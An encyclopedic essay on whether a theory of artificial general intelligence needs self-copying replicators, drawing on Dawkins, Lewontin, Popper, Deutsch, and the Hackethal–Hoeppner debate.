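# Must a theory of artificial general intelligence include replicators?

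## What a replicator is and what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system that can learn and solve problems across the whole range that humans can. No theory of AGI is generally accepted, and researchers disagree even about what the basic parts of one should be. One proposal, based on evolutionary biology, is that ideas inside a mind copy themselves, the copies vary and compete, and the competition produces new knowledge. On this view, a theory of AGI needs replicators. A replicator is something that copies itself or is copied by other machinery, and whose own features affect how often it is copied. Genes are the standard example.

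Two independent AGI researchers, Dennis Hackethal and Ella Hoeppner, argued over this proposal in July 2020 in a two-hour episode of Hackethal's podcast *Artificial Creativity*. His notes to the episode, "Theories of AGI", describe a disagreement about "the role of replicators in any theory of AGI". Hackethal holds that minds create knowledge through ideas that copy themselves, while Hoeppner holds that a mind can vary its ideas and discard the bad ones without copying any. The argument was friendly, and Hackethal counted her among perhaps a handful of people whose approach to AGI nobody had refuted.

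They both start from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism (guessing at solutions and eliminating errors), and draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who developed Popper's ideas. This affects what they mean by AGI. *The Current State of CTP Theory* (2020), which Hoeppner posted a week before the podcast, defines an AGI as a program that can perform any mental task a human can. Her essay *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* instead defines it as a universal knowledge creator, able to create the knowledge to explain anything that can be explained. A system might do much of the mental work humans do and still not meet the second definition, so a claim about what AGI requires can be true under one definition and false under the other.

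### Dawkins's replicator

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) to have a word more general than "gene". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001, revised 2022) reports that he defined a replicator in a later book as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". This definition is broad enough to include a page in a photocopier, even if nothing on the page affects how many copies are made. Dawkins therefore singled out active replicators, which influence how likely they are to be copied, and the dispute about AGI concerns only these.

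Dawkins characterized replicators by their longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity. Longevity is a property of the type rather than the physical object. A gene loses half its substance each time it replicates, but the information in its structure lasts through a line of copies. Fecundity is the rate at which copies appear. Fidelity is the accuracy of those copies. For ideas that pass between people, Aunger explains fidelity as a replicator's ability to retain its information content along the way.

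Fecundity and fidelity trade off against each other. Suppose each instance of a type leaves *w* copies and then disappears, and a fraction *q* of the copies are accurate. The number of accurate instances then changes by a factor of *wq* in each round. A type that leaves three copies, half of them accurate on average, grows by a factor of 1.5. A rival that leaves two copies, both accurate, grows by a factor of 2 and so comes to outnumber it. In 1966 the biologist George Williams, whose work Dawkins built on, included a similar requirement when he defined a gene as hereditary information under a selection bias several or many times greater than its rate of change.

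This requirement is why Dawkins denied that whole organisms are replicators. Sexual reproduction breaks up each parent's combination of genes and assembles a new one, and changes to an organism's body during its life generally do not pass to its offspring. He called organisms "vehicles", which interact with the environment in ways that help the replicators inside them multiply. Anyone who applies this scheme to minds has to find counterparts for replicators and vehicles and, in particular, say what counts as the same idea after copying.

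### Natural selection without replicators

Selection is a process by which some variants persist or spread more than others because of their features. Dawkins thought that evolution by natural selection cannot happen without replicators. An older way of describing it does not mention them. The best-known version comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 set out three conditions on a population, meaning a set of candidates that exist at the same time:

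- **Variation:** the members differ from one another.
- **Differences in fitness:** some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. A variant's fitness is the factor by which its share grows relative to its rivals in one round of selection.
- **Heredity:** offspring resemble their own parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation.

Resemblance is a weaker requirement than copying. Imagine that a child's height were always the exact average of its parents' heights, and take three couples: 150 cm with 170 cm, 160 cm with 180 cm, and 170 cm with 190 cm. Their children grow to 160, 170 and 180 cm. No child has the height of either parent, so by Dawkins's standard nothing has copied a height. But suppose the shortest couple has one child, the middle couple two and the tallest three. The average height then rises from 170 cm among the parents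 to about 173 cm among the children, and it would have stayed at 170 cm if every couple had had the same number. Lewontin's conditions hold and the population evolves. (Real human height depends on many genes that do copy very accurately, so the example is about logic and not about human biology.)

Biologists measure heredity by heritability, which is roughly the slope of the line relating the average trait of offspring to the trait of their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of entities that reproduce alone. Those of size 0.75 leave three offspring each, with an average size of 0.85, and those of size 1 leave four, with an average size of 0.9. The parents differ by 0.25 and their average offspring by 0.05, so heritability is 0.2. If the two types start out equally common, the average size rises from 0.875 to about 0.879. Selection accounts for all of this small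 increase, because the average would have stayed at 0.875 if both types had left the same number of offspring.

In a second version of the case, the smaller entities have offspring of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while the larger ones have two offspring of 0.75 and two of 1.25. No offspring of a larger entity matches its parent, but the average offspring in each family does. Heritability is therefore 1, and selection has its full effect, raising the population average to about 0.893. So a heritability of 1 does not show that anything copied, even though perfect copying in a constant environment guarantees that value.

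The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith concluded from considerations like these that the replicator analysis describes "a special case" of what Lewontin's approach covers. John Wilkins, a philosopher who was once a firm enthusiast for memes (ideas or behaviours that people copy from one another), came to a similar view in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a post on his blog Evolving Thoughts. He argued that evolution needs only material things that produce offspring resembling them, which he called "reproducers", using the philosopher James Griesemer's term. Accurate copying of digital information is one way to get that resemblance, but Wilkins thought culture contains very little such copying.

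Another argument concerns the origin of life. The first replicating molecules must have come from something that did not replicate, and some form of selection may already have been at work there. In the simplest case, nothing has offspring, and stable molecules make up a growing share of the total because they outlast unstable ones. But nothing replaces the molecules that are lost, so the population shrinks towards zero. A mind that kept producing new ideas would not have this problem, which is one reason the simplest case is of interest for AGI. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat simulated populations that began without heredity, in which small random mutations could raise or lower how faithfully traits were passed on. The populations tended to evolve towards replication. This suggests that replicators need not be there at the start, but it also gives their defenders some support, since selection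 seems to favour accurate copying once it can arise.

### What defenders of the replicator answer

Defenders of the replicator account can accept all of these examples but dispute how they are described. They can argue that when offspring differ from their parents, a source other than selection has added new variation to the population, much as mutation does. Lewontin's conditions would then describe selection mixed with something else, while the replicator account describes what selection would do by itself. This is a fair point about how to divide up an explanation, but it is no reason to think that the mixed process fails to produce adaptations.

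Another answer is to describe things more coarsely. No two physical objects are identical in every detail, so calling anything a copy ignores some differences, and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Maarten Boudry have defended ignoring many of them in the case of culture. Two people's versions of a recipe can then count as copies even if the wording differs. But if there is no principled way to choose the level of detail, almost anything with heredity is a replicator at some level, and the claim that evolution needs replicators no longer rules anything out. This problem is especially serious for ideas, because it is unclear when a reworded or half-remembered thought is still the same thought.

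The most useful point in the replicator's favour is probably a practical one, that accurate copying avoids the loss of variation seen in the height example. The parents there ranged from 150 to 190 cm and the children only from 160 to 180. When couples form at random, averaging halves the variance in each generation. After ten generations about a thousandth of it remains, and unless new variation keeps arising, selection has almost nothing left to work on. With accurate copying, a rare improvement can spread without dilution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that high fidelity helps adaptive evolution but denies that evolution depends on it. There may be other ways to keep an improvement intact, and an obvious one is to store it without copying it.

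Some of the disagreement is about definitions. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Replication* treated selection as two processes, replication and interaction with the environment, which makes selection without replication impossible by definition. Hackethal (2020), in *The Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind*, also uses "selection" to mean differences in the rate of replication. Hoeppner follows the psychologist Donald Campbell and speaks of variation and selective retention, where retention means keeping the variants that pass a test, whether or not anything copies them. Hackethal and Hoeppner may therefore disagree about whether selection occurs in a mind without replicators while agreeing about how that mind works.

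### Where the replicators would be

"A theory of AGI must include replicators" can mean at least three things, depending on where the replicators are supposed to be.

Replicators might exist inside a single mind. Hackethal and Hoeppner argue about this possibility, and Hackethal's article explicitly sets aside ideas that spread between people. Selection can happen within one individual, as it does in the immune system. The genes of certain immune cells mutate at a very high rate, the cells that recognise an invader multiply, and during an infection their descendants bind to it more and more tightly. These adaptations are lost when the organism dies. Immune cells copy themselves, but an evolutionary account of thought need not include copying. *Natural Evolution at the Level of the Individual Mind* (2025), a preprint, pairs genetic variation with imagination and association, selection with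 the retention of thoughts that improve coherence or prediction, and inheritance with the stabilisation of mental configurations in memory. Stabilising a configuration is different from making a second one, so one can accept that evolution happens within the mind and still doubt that it involves replicators.

The replicators might instead pass between minds, as memes do. A person who grew up without language or inherited ideas would presumably think much less well than one who had both, so someone could argue that general intelligence depends on replicators in the surrounding culture. That argument could hold even if the mind copies nothing internally.

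Replicators might instead be in the process that produces the mind. Genes are replicators, and their evolution built the human brain. This doesn't mean that the brain works by evolution, since genes also built the heart, which doesn't. For artificial systems, the analogous process is developers and markets keeping some systems and dropping others. *The Selfish Machine* stresses that this can be far from Darwinian competition, because the people doing the selecting have foresight and may favour traits such as docility. It argues that truly Darwinian selection would begin if AI systems reproduced without human supervision. In either case, the selection process doesn't settle what has to happen inside a system for it to think.

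### How strong the claim is

The claim also comes in three strengths. The strongest version is that general intelligence is impossible without replicators. A single general intelligence that worked without them would refute this, as would a proof that some other mechanism can do everything they do. A weaker version is that general intelligence is impractical without them, because other designs might work in principle but would need too much time, memory or computing power. Testing this requires comparing the resources that different designs need, since an alternative could exist and still be impractical. The third version is that no good explanation of intelligence leaves replicators out. Someone could hold this even about a system that an engineer had built without thinking about replicators.

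Hackethal's position is closest to the claim about explanation, but milder than the version just given. In his article he calls himself "agnostic on the question of necessity" and argues that replication lets us explain many things we could not otherwise explain as well or as easily. Hoeppner (2021), in *Some Criticisms of the Neo-Darwinian Theory of the Mind*, replied that replication explains nothing extra, because the mind would behave the same way if a number attached to each idea replaced its copies.

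Most arguments in the dispute support or weaken only one of these claims, though people on both sides sometimes apply them to the others. Hoeppner also objects that copies waste memory. If she is right, that counts against replicators as a practical design, but a wasteful mechanism is still possible, and human brains could even use it. The height example shows that evolution is possible without copying, so it takes a further argument to get from "minds must evolve their ideas" to the boldest claim, "minds must copy their ideas." The example doesn't refute the practical claim, and the loss of variation under blending even lends that claim some support.

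## The argument that knowledge comes only from evolution

The most ambitious philosophical case for replicators in AGI starts from a general question, which is how anything that looks designed can come to exist. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Adapted information, meaning information that suits a purpose, needs an explanation.
2. The only known explanation is evolution.
3. Evolution is replication with variation and selection.
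4. A general intelligence creates adapted information.
5. So a general intelligence must contain replicators.

Popper proposed that knowledge grows by something like natural selection. Deutsch added the claim that biological evolution and human minds are its only known sources. Elliot Temple, a philosopher who builds on both and calls his system Critical Fallibilism, treats ideas as literal replicators. All three use "knowledge" to mean information adapted to a purpose, whether or not anyone believes it. Anyone who follows them and defines an AGI as a universal knowledge creator has already accepted the fourth premise, so the argument depends on the first three and on whether the conclusion follows.

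### Why adapted information needs explaining

*The Evolution of Culture* (Deutsch, Taking Children Seriously, 2023) gives a usable definition of adaptation. Something is adapted to causing an event if it causes that event more reliably than all, or nearly all, of its close variants do. A key with five notches, each cut to one of six depths, can take 7,776 forms, and nearly all of them fail to open a given lock. By contrast, you could chip a pebble in thousands of ways and it would still do whatever pebbles do about as well as before. Chance might produce the right five-notch key, but it would almost certainly not produce the right fifty-notch key, which is one of more than 10^38 possibilities.

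The clergyman William Paley made a similar point about a watch in 1802, and inferred that living things must have had a designer. This doesn't solve the problem, since a designer who can make an eye must already have a great deal of adapted information, which also needs explaining. Stein and Lipton (1989) call this the problem of fit, and describe three cases of it that Campbell wanted one theory to cover: the fit between organisms and their environments, between visual perception and the world, and between scientific theories and what they describe. The first premise seems right, because a scientific theory needs explaining as much as an eye does, and saying that a clever person thought of it is no better an answer than Paley's.

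### Whether evolution is the only known explanation

Bruce Nielson, who hosts the podcast *The Theory of Anything* with Peter Johansen, calls Deutsch's claim the "two sources hypothesis". He introduced it in *Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge*, the first episode of a six-part series that tests it. Temple's version is stronger. According to CF Dictionary's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, exactly two processes create design, genetic evolution and intelligent thought, and thought is the same process "running on a different replicator". (The dictionary is an unsigned glossary of Critical Fallibilism, hosted apart from Temple's own site. The entry lists three essays from that site as its primary sources, so it is a second-hand account of his views.)

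If thought is evolution running on a different replicator, then a program that thinks must contain that replicator, so a theory of artificial general intelligence must include it. A designer who accepted this would try to build a part that generates conjectures, a part that generates criticisms and a part that judges whether the criticisms succeed. The same part might generate both, since a criticism is also a conjecture. New conjectures would start from some of the earlier ones, which on this view makes the process replication with variation.

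The usual defence of the second premise is that it has no rivals. One objection is that the human brain is an obvious rival, since it creates knowledge much faster than biological evolution. Defenders answer that "the brain did it" explains nothing until someone says how. This is correct, but it weakens their own position, because if nobody knows how brains create knowledge, nobody knows that they do it by evolution. We then understand the mechanism of only one of Deutsch's two sources. Paley could also have argued that his explanation of living things had no rivals, since most of his readers would have taken only a designer seriously, but his explanation was wrong.

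A follower of Popper can accept all this, because Popper thought that even the best theory is only a guess that has survived criticism so far. Evolution would then be the best available account of how minds create knowledge, and AGI researchers should work with it until somebody offers a better one. (Deutsch rejects the best-known alternative, updating probabilities in light of evidence.) This is reasonable advice about research, but it doesn't support the "must" in the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* similarly treats whether trial-and-error accounts of science work as an empirical question that depends on someone developing adequate models.

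### What Popper meant by natural selection

Popper is the oldest authority for the argument, but his own claim was more modest. Nanay (2011), in *Popper's Darwinian Analogy*, traces this claim through his publications and letters. In a 1937 talk, Popper described trial and error as the method by which people tackle problems and organisms adapt. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he wrote that we prefer the theory which "by natural selection, proves itself the fittest to survive". Both passages are about testing rival guesses. In the same book he set aside the question of how a new idea occurs to someone as irrelevant to the logical analysis of science, so his theory can't show whether a mind copies ideas.

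Nanay describes the analogy in the philosopher David Hull's terms, in which selection consists of replication followed by interaction. Forming a conjecture then corresponds to replication. But the biologist Ernst Mayr called the first step "variation", and that word fits Popper's conjectures at least as well.

Popper also changed his mind about how far the analogy went. At first he thought mutations and conjectures were both random. In the 1960s the philosopher Imre Lakatos and others in his circle argued that scientists don't guess at random, because they change a research programme in response to objections. By 1965 Popper accepted that an organism learns from its mistakes and so makes certain trials less often. To keep the analogy, he began looking for ways mutations might also behave as if past errors had guided them. In 1973 he wrote a paper arguing that biologists could not exclude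 a mechanism for inheriting acquired characteristics, but *Nature* rejected the paper.

Nanay thinks Popper didn't need any of this. Suppose an animal 12 feet tall has offspring of 10, 12 and 14 feet, and only the tallest survives. The survivor's offspring are 12, 14 and 16 feet tall, and again only the tallest survives. The mutations are as blind in the second round as in the first, but they start from 14 feet instead of 12. Science, as Lakatos described it, is cumulative in the same way, because scientists go on to modify the theories that survive criticism. Nanay claims only that anyone who wants to use the analogy should use this version, not that the similarity explains how science grows.

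His example has one survivor in each round. An engineer who tried changes to a single drawing one at a time and kept the improvements would make the same kind of progress. The part of natural selection that carries over most convincingly to science therefore does not require a population of copies.

### What copying would add

The glossary's account of Critical Fallibilism calls ideas replicators but gives copying little role. Brainstorming supplies variation and criticism supplies selection. CF Dictionary's *Evolution (epistemic)* adds inheritance, which it describes as keeping the surviving ideas and building on them. Criticism either refutes an idea or fails to, and CF Dictionary's *Digital Error Correction* credits Temple with the argument for this yes-or-no approach. A computer chip that treats any voltage near 100 as "on" and any voltage near 0 as "off" can correct small fluctuations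 by rounding them, whereas a system that accepts every value in between cannot tell a fluctuation from a signal. Temple thinks criticism needs definite categories for the same reason.

Yes-or-no selection makes the number of copies uninformative. In the standard equation for population dynamics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a type's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness of the population:

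p′ = p × w / w̄

If criticism only refutes or fails to refute, an idea's fitness *w* is 0 if it is refuted and 1 otherwise. Suppose three rival ideas make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the copies in a mind, and a criticism refutes the first. The average fitness is 0.5, so the other two rise to 60 and 40 per cent. Their ratio is still 3 to 2, and further criticism can't change it without eliminating one of them. A list with one entry per idea, from which the mind deletes whatever it refutes, would hold the same information about which ideas have survived.

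Hoeppner is not the only AGI researcher to describe the creation of knowledge without copying. The AGI with Carlos podcast episode *Progress & Knowledge* lists the elements of this process as variation, selection, attention and knowledge.

A better argument for copying is that new conjectures build on old ones. If I modify an idea, most of the old idea is still there in the new one, so it seems natural to call the new one an imperfect copy. But building on an old idea doesn't require copying it. Suppose I want to improve a paper aeroplane. I could fold a second aeroplane like the first with one change, throw both and keep the better one. Or I could bend a flap on the only aeroplane I have, throw it, and bend the flap back if it flies worse. Both methods build on the earlier design, and both have variation, selection and steady improvement, but the second never involves a second aeroplane.

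A theory of replicators needs a population in which better ideas leave more copies. Defenders can point out that thinking often needs the old and new versions of an idea at once. Physicists who learn relativity still know Newton's theory, and they could hardly compare the two otherwise. So minds probably hold some content more than once, but this is far from being such a population.

### Nielson's counterexamples

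Nielson's series discusses several processes that seem to create adapted information and fall under neither of Deutsch's sources. They don't all count against the same premise.

In Deutsch's own example, a robot learns to walk by genetic programming. This method starts with a collection of programs, many of them useless. The computer runs each one on the robot or a simulation of it, measures how well the robot walks, copies the better programs with random changes, and repeats. After enough rounds the robot walks, using a program that nobody wrote. If this is knowledge, then knowledge has more than the two sources Deutsch counts. But the example does not challenge the third premise, because the programs are replicators in the full sense, since how well they make the robot walk affects how often the computer copies them.

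The immune system is a similar case to the robot, because its cells are replicators too. One could maintain that only two processes create design by classifying the cells' adaptation within a single body as biological evolution. That would be reasonable, but "biological evolution" would then cover any variation and selection among living cells, including any that turned out to happen in a brain. This problem matters less for Temple's version of the argument. If a single process runs on different replicators, the number of kinds of replicator hardly matters, and Temple could drop his claim that exactly two processes create design without weakening the argument for AGI.

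An animal that learns by trial and error is a more serious problem. Imagine a rat in a maze with ten junctions, each offering a left and a right turn, where only one of the 1,024 possible routes leads to food. The rat tries different turns until it learns to run straight to the food. Its memory of the route meets Deutsch's definition of adaptation, because changing any one of the ten turns would stop it from reaching the food. Yet the process needn't involve a replicator. On the psychologist B. F. Skinner's theory of operant conditioning, which he modelled on Darwinian selection, the consequences of a behaviour make the animal more or less likely to repeat it. A single tendency gets stronger or weaker without being copied. If that is how the rat learns, the case counts against both "only two sources" and "only replicators".

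Defenders could say that each run through the maze copies the last one, so successful behaviours do replicate. But then every habit that grows stronger is a replicator, and the third premise no longer describes a mechanism that a designer could build or leave out. They could also suggest that something in the rat's brain makes copies while the rat learns. That may be true, but it would have to be discovered by studying rats, and the argument was supposed to show that there must be replicators without such evidence.

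Nielson's *Counter Examples To Deutsch's Theory of Knowledge?* also lists trade secrets. Human minds create these, so unlike the other cases, they don't challenge the claim that knowledge has only two sources. They seem to bear instead on the idea that knowledge lasts by causing itself to be copied. A firm's secret formula can stay in use for a century because its owners allow very few copies.

### Whether the replies are circular

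Followers of Popper's approach, who often call themselves critical rationalists, have two replies. One is that the knowledge in these cases came from somewhere else. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* compares a dog with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Evolution supplied the knowledge the dog uses, and the programmers, who "expended the creativity", supplied the knowledge AlphaGo uses.

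The reply that the programmer supplied the knowledge has some merit. A programmer who wants a robot to walk chooses the instructions its programs can contain and the test they must pass, and may adjust both many times before anything works. If the available instructions are "lift leg" and "swing leg forward", the programmer has already solved much of the problem. One could investigate how much is left for the search, for instance by giving it only raw motor commands, or a robot that wasn't designed with walking in mind. The reply is circular only if its sole evidence is that programs can't create knowledge.

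The argument is much weaker in the case of the rat. Genes built a brain that can learn mazes, but they can't contain the layout of a maze that someone built last week. The ten correct turns are ten bits of adapted information that were not in the rat before it explored. If we credit them to the evolution of the rat's brain, we should also credit Einstein's theories to the evolution of his. AlphaGo poses a similar problem, because its programmers were far weaker players than the program. Similarly, the computer scientist Simon Colton, who was no expert in number theory, wrote a program that forms conjectures in that field and tries to refute them.

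Defenders sometimes add that a program can't create knowledge because its output is already contained in its code, as the conclusions of a deduction are contained in its premises. But the same reasoning applies to a simulation of evolution, which is also a computation, because its code, inputs and random numbers determine its output. Simulated evolution could then never create knowledge, however many replicators it had. Human thought couldn't either, if the brain is a kind of computer, as Deutsch believes.

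The other reply is that what the robot and the rat acquire isn't knowledge. *The Constructor Theory of Knowledge* discusses this reply using Deutsch's criterion that knowledge is adapted information that causes itself to remain so. The robot's program seems to qualify, because it stays in the computer's memory as a result of walking well, but Deutsch doesn't count it. Nielson then tried a more formal version of the criterion from constructor theory. This approach to physics, developed by Deutsch and the physicist Chiara Marletto, describes the world in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. In *Knowledge vs. Simul-Knowledge*, Nielson argued that the excluded cases fit this theory as it stands, and that excluding them requires "implicit additional criteria".

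Whether the argument is circular depends on those criteria. If knowledge is defined as what biological evolution and human minds create, the claim that it has only these two sources is trivially true. The second premise is also trivially true if only the products of replicators count as adapted information. *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* describes a related weakness in Campbell's theory, which is that blind variation and selective retention may be true of evolution by definition and so may not explain the detailed causes of cultural change.

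One independent criterion would be that knowledge has to explain something. The robot and the rat don't explain anything, but genes don't either. Applying the criterion consistently would therefore rule out biological evolution as a source of knowledge and leave only human minds, and the dispute is about how human minds work.

A more promising criterion is open-endedness. An immune system only makes better antibodies, and the robot's search only produces ways of walking. Biological evolution has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, and people have produced everything from keys to theories of gravity, with no apparent limit for either. Nielson raises a version of this criterion when he asks whether human knowledge differs in kind from what animals and immune systems acquire, or comes from a broader and deeper search. The criterion is not circular, because we can check how varied a process's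 products are without knowing whether it uses replicators. It also fits the fourth premise well, since generality distinguishes an AGI from the robot.

But it leaves little evidence for the second premise. Of the two known cases of open-ended creation, one runs on replicators, and nobody has established how the other works. The robot's programs and the immune cells are also replicators, but their searches stay narrow, so replication isn't enough to make a process open-ended, though it may be necessary.

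The argument over Deutsch's sources continued in December 2025, when Nielson and Johansen (2025) released an episode called *Campbell vs Deutsch*. Nielson asked whether the growth of knowledge is rare, which he tentatively took to be Deutsch's view, or happens at every level of nature, as Campbell thought. He also asked whether Campbell's blind, incremental variation and selection can be reconciled with Deutsch's emphasis on creativity and explanation. To a large extent they probably can, if Campbell was describing what all these processes have in common and Deutsch is interested in the few that have no known limit. Reconciling them would not help the case for replicators, however, because Campbell's theory requires only that good variants be kept, and Deutsch's two-sources claim includes human minds as a source of knowledge without specifying what happens inside them.

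## Hackethal's theory of self-copying ideas

Hackethal's "neo-Darwinian theory of the mind" is an attempt to explain what happens inside a mind when it creates knowledge, which Deutsch's claim about the sources of knowledge leaves open. Hackethal, a software engineer in Silicon Valley, set out the theory in 2020 in an article for *Conjecture Magazine* and in *A Window on Intelligence*, a book for general readers. In the book, he proposes a research programme for building truly intelligent software and offers a new explanation of how people evolved. Both depend on ideas that copy themselves inside one person's head.

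Hackethal thinks Popper's theory of knowledge needs an addition similar to the one genetics made to Darwin's theory. Darwin knew that offspring resemble their parents but had no good explanation of why, and genetics later provided one. The combined theory is usually called "neo-Darwinian."

### The two gaps in Popper

One gap is where conjectures come from. Popper could set that question aside, but a programmer who wants to build a mind can't, because the program has to produce them. Hackethal's answer is that conjectures come from copying errors. When an idea copies itself imperfectly, the result is a new idea, or conjecture.

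The other gap is that Popper never identified a replicator in the mind, something that plays the role of a gene. Hackethal proposes that ideas play this role.

This is a gap only for someone who already thinks evolution needs a replicator, and a follower of Campbell would deny that it does. The gap about conjectures exists on any view, but filling it doesn't require copying, because any process that alters an idea would produce new ones.

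### One idea in the pool

The theory starts with a single idea that happens to cause copies of itself in the same mind. The copies can do the same, so one idea becomes a pool. Some copies contain errors, which gives the pool variety. Memory is limited, so the variants that make copies faster take up more and more of it and the rest disappear. This process is all the theory means by competition between ideas, and it requires no intent in the ideas and no part of the mind to choose between them.

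A boy who plays beside a pond has the idea "stones sink". The idea has copied itself until it fills his mind, which has room for a hundred instances. In one of them, an error has changed "stones" to "heavy things". Suppose that an idea copies itself whenever the boy meets something it applies to. "Heavy things sink" also applies to bricks and coins, so suppose that its one instance leaves three copies in a round, while each of the 99 instances of "stones sink" leaves two, and that the old instances then vanish. There are now 201 copies for a hundred places, and chance decides which of them stay.

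The new idea could die out at this point, since there is about a one-in-eight chance that all three of its copies are lost. If it survives the first few rounds, the ratio of its copies to those of the older idea grows by about half each round. The older idea's lead of 99 to 1 is gone after roughly twelve rounds, and after twenty the new idea makes up about 97 per cent of the pool. Meanwhile, further errors will have produced variants of the new idea, and the process continues with them.

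The boy has generalized from a fact about stones to a rule about heavy things without deliberately working it out. The rule is false, because logs float. On Hackethal's theory, this generalization is creativity at its lowest level.

### What the theory would explain

Hackethal uses the theory to explain why some memories last and why people believe some things rather than others. A memory would last for as long as its copies replaced themselves at least as fast as the brain lost them, and forgetting would be a kind of extinction. Of two rival beliefs, a person would hold the one that had spread further. This is attractive because it separates an idea's success from its usefulness. An advertising jingle can stay in someone's head for forty years while an important phone number is forgotten by the evening, and a theory on which ideas persist because they spread can account for both.

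Hackethal also uses the theory to explain how creativity began. In Hoeppner's summary, the minds of some pre-human species contained ideas that stayed much the same throughout an animal's life. Then a genetic mutation allowed one or more of the ideas in a mind to start copying themselves. Different replicators began to compete, and general intelligence eventually emerged from the competition. On this account, creativity had a definite beginning rather than developing gradually from improvements in animal learning. This fits Hackethal's view that animals are neither intelligent nor conscious, a topic he covered when he discussed his book on the podcast Do Explain.

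Hackethal calls himself agnostic about whether replication is necessary when replying to Hoeppner's claim that evolution can happen without it, so he leaves open there whether evolution in general needs copying. He claims only that copying explains more about the mind. Yet the article concludes that building AGI will need this theory "or something like it".

Whether these statements are consistent depends on what "something like it" covers. If it includes evolutionary theories without copying, such as Hoeppner's, the statements are consistent, but the conclusion isn't about replicators. If it covers only theories with replicators, the conclusion is that replicators are necessary, and explaining more isn't enough to support that. Flapping is part of the best explanation of how birds stay up, for example, but it isn't necessary for flight, since aeroplanes fly without it.

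### Whether copying would have harmed its first owner

In a 2021 essay, Hoeppner disputes the theory's account of how self-copying ideas first arose. Each new copy of an idea needs some memory, and a brain that had never contained such ideas would be unlikely to have any to spare. The copies would therefore take space from memories the animal needed, the animal would do worse than its rivals, and the mutation would disappear. She compares the result to brain cancer.

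Assuming that the animal had spare memory doesn't help much. If the number of copies doubled every day, a single idea would become more than a million in twenty days, and an animal with ten times as much room would fill it between three and four days later. So a defender of the theory needs something that limits the number of copies. Ordinary forgetting might have removed unused memories almost as fast as the copies appeared, or the mutation might have affected only one small region of the brain. Either is possible, but each adds a lucky condition to an explanation that already depends on a lucky mutation.

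A better reply is that biology has a precedent in jumping genes, which are stretches of DNA that insert copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Together with their remains, they make up close to half of human DNA. Most do nothing for us, and some cause disease by landing in the middle of a working gene. Our ancestors survived them, evolved ways to suppress them, and put a few to use. So a replicator can get started inside an organism unprepared for it, and Hoeppner's argument doesn't show that the first copying idea must have been ruinous.

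But the comparison fails because ideas are not inherited. Jumping genes pass to the next generation with the rest of the DNA, whereas a pool of ideas is lost when the animal dies. Its offspring inherit only the mutation, so each must grow a new pool from nothing. The mutation would spread only if these pools did their owners more good than harm within one lifetime. Copying errors in a few animal ideas would have to produce something useful very quickly, and it is hard to see why they would.

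This is a serious objection to Hackethal's account of human origins. It matters much less for AGI, because an engineer can give the pool its own memory and cap its size.

### Where criticism would come from

Hoeppner's other objection applies to both the design and the history. She accepts that copying errors could produce conjectures, but she doesn't see how the theory explains criticism. Criticism in Popper's sense means finding a contradiction among ideas, and intelligent minds look for contradictions and try to resolve them.

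If the boy at the pond sees a log floating, he has the ideas "heavy things sink", "this log is heavy" and "this log is floating", which can't all be true. For Popper, learning starts with such a contradiction. In the pool of self-copying ideas, the contradiction need not have any effect. "Heavy things sink" copies itself whenever the boy meets something heavy, so seeing the heavy log float produces more copies of the false idea.

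That result follows from assuming that an idea copies itself whenever it applies to something. If an idea instead copied itself whenever it predicted correctly, the log would have counted against the rule. But then the programmer would have put in a test of ideas by hand, and the point of the theory was that the high-level behaviour Popper described would emerge from the copying.

Defenders can reasonably answer that selection for spreading can produce replicators that attack other replicators, as when bacteria evolve toxins that kill rival strains. A criticism is itself an idea, and one that stopped its rivals from copying themselves would gain the memory they had occupied. In a large and varied pool of ideas, one like "that can't be right, because the log floats" might appear by accident and then thrive at the expense of the rule it attacks. Hoeppner allows that something like this may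 develop, but she asks how it would and what selection pressure would favour it.

The bacterial case shows why she is right to ask. A toxin benefits the strain that makes it whenever it kills competitors, whatever they are like. An idea could likewise suppress its rivals by making a subject frightening or boring to think about, and many people have ideas that do this. Selection for spreading would reward this kind of suppression as well as criticism, the narrower kind in which one idea loses ground because it contradicts another.

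Criticism might arise when people act on their ideas. If the boy wants an anchor for his toy boat, "heavy things sink" implies that a piece of log would do, while "logs float" implies that he should find a stone. He can try only one of these at a time. If success led to more copying, contradictory ideas would compete to determine the same decision, and the one that worked would spread. This is probably the most promising way to get criticism from a pool of ideas, but it needs a rule connecting success to copying, and it applies only to ideas that people act on. But physicists also find contradictions between theories of the early universe when no action depends on which theory is right.

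The objection applies to any theory in which ideas do nothing except spread, so it is not an argument for leaving out replicators in particular. Hoeppner thinks her own variant, in which a number stands in for the copies of each idea, fails at the same point.

### Goertzel's different measure of fitness

An earlier evolutionary theory of the mind gives ideas a role besides copying themselves. In *The Evolving Mind* (1993), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes an idea's fitness depend on the ideas around it. In his theory, memory consists mainly of procedures, and a mind works well when related procedures are near each other, because it can then reason by analogy from one to the next.

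New information keeps disturbing this arrangement, so the mind has to keep reorganising itself. Goertzel describes one way it could do so:

1. Take a procedure and find another that shares a pattern with it.
2. Swap their places in the network.
3. Keep the swap if the network then shows more pattern in the two of them than before. Otherwise try the next candidate.

The chance that a procedure stays where it is comes to depend on how closely its neighbours relate to it. Goertzel calls this evolution by natural selection, although the procedures only change places and nothing copies itself.

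Fitting in with neighbours is still too different from criticism, though it seems closer to it than spreading does. "Heavy things sink" and "heavy things float" contradict each other but have nearly everything else in common, so they could easily be neighbours in such a memory.

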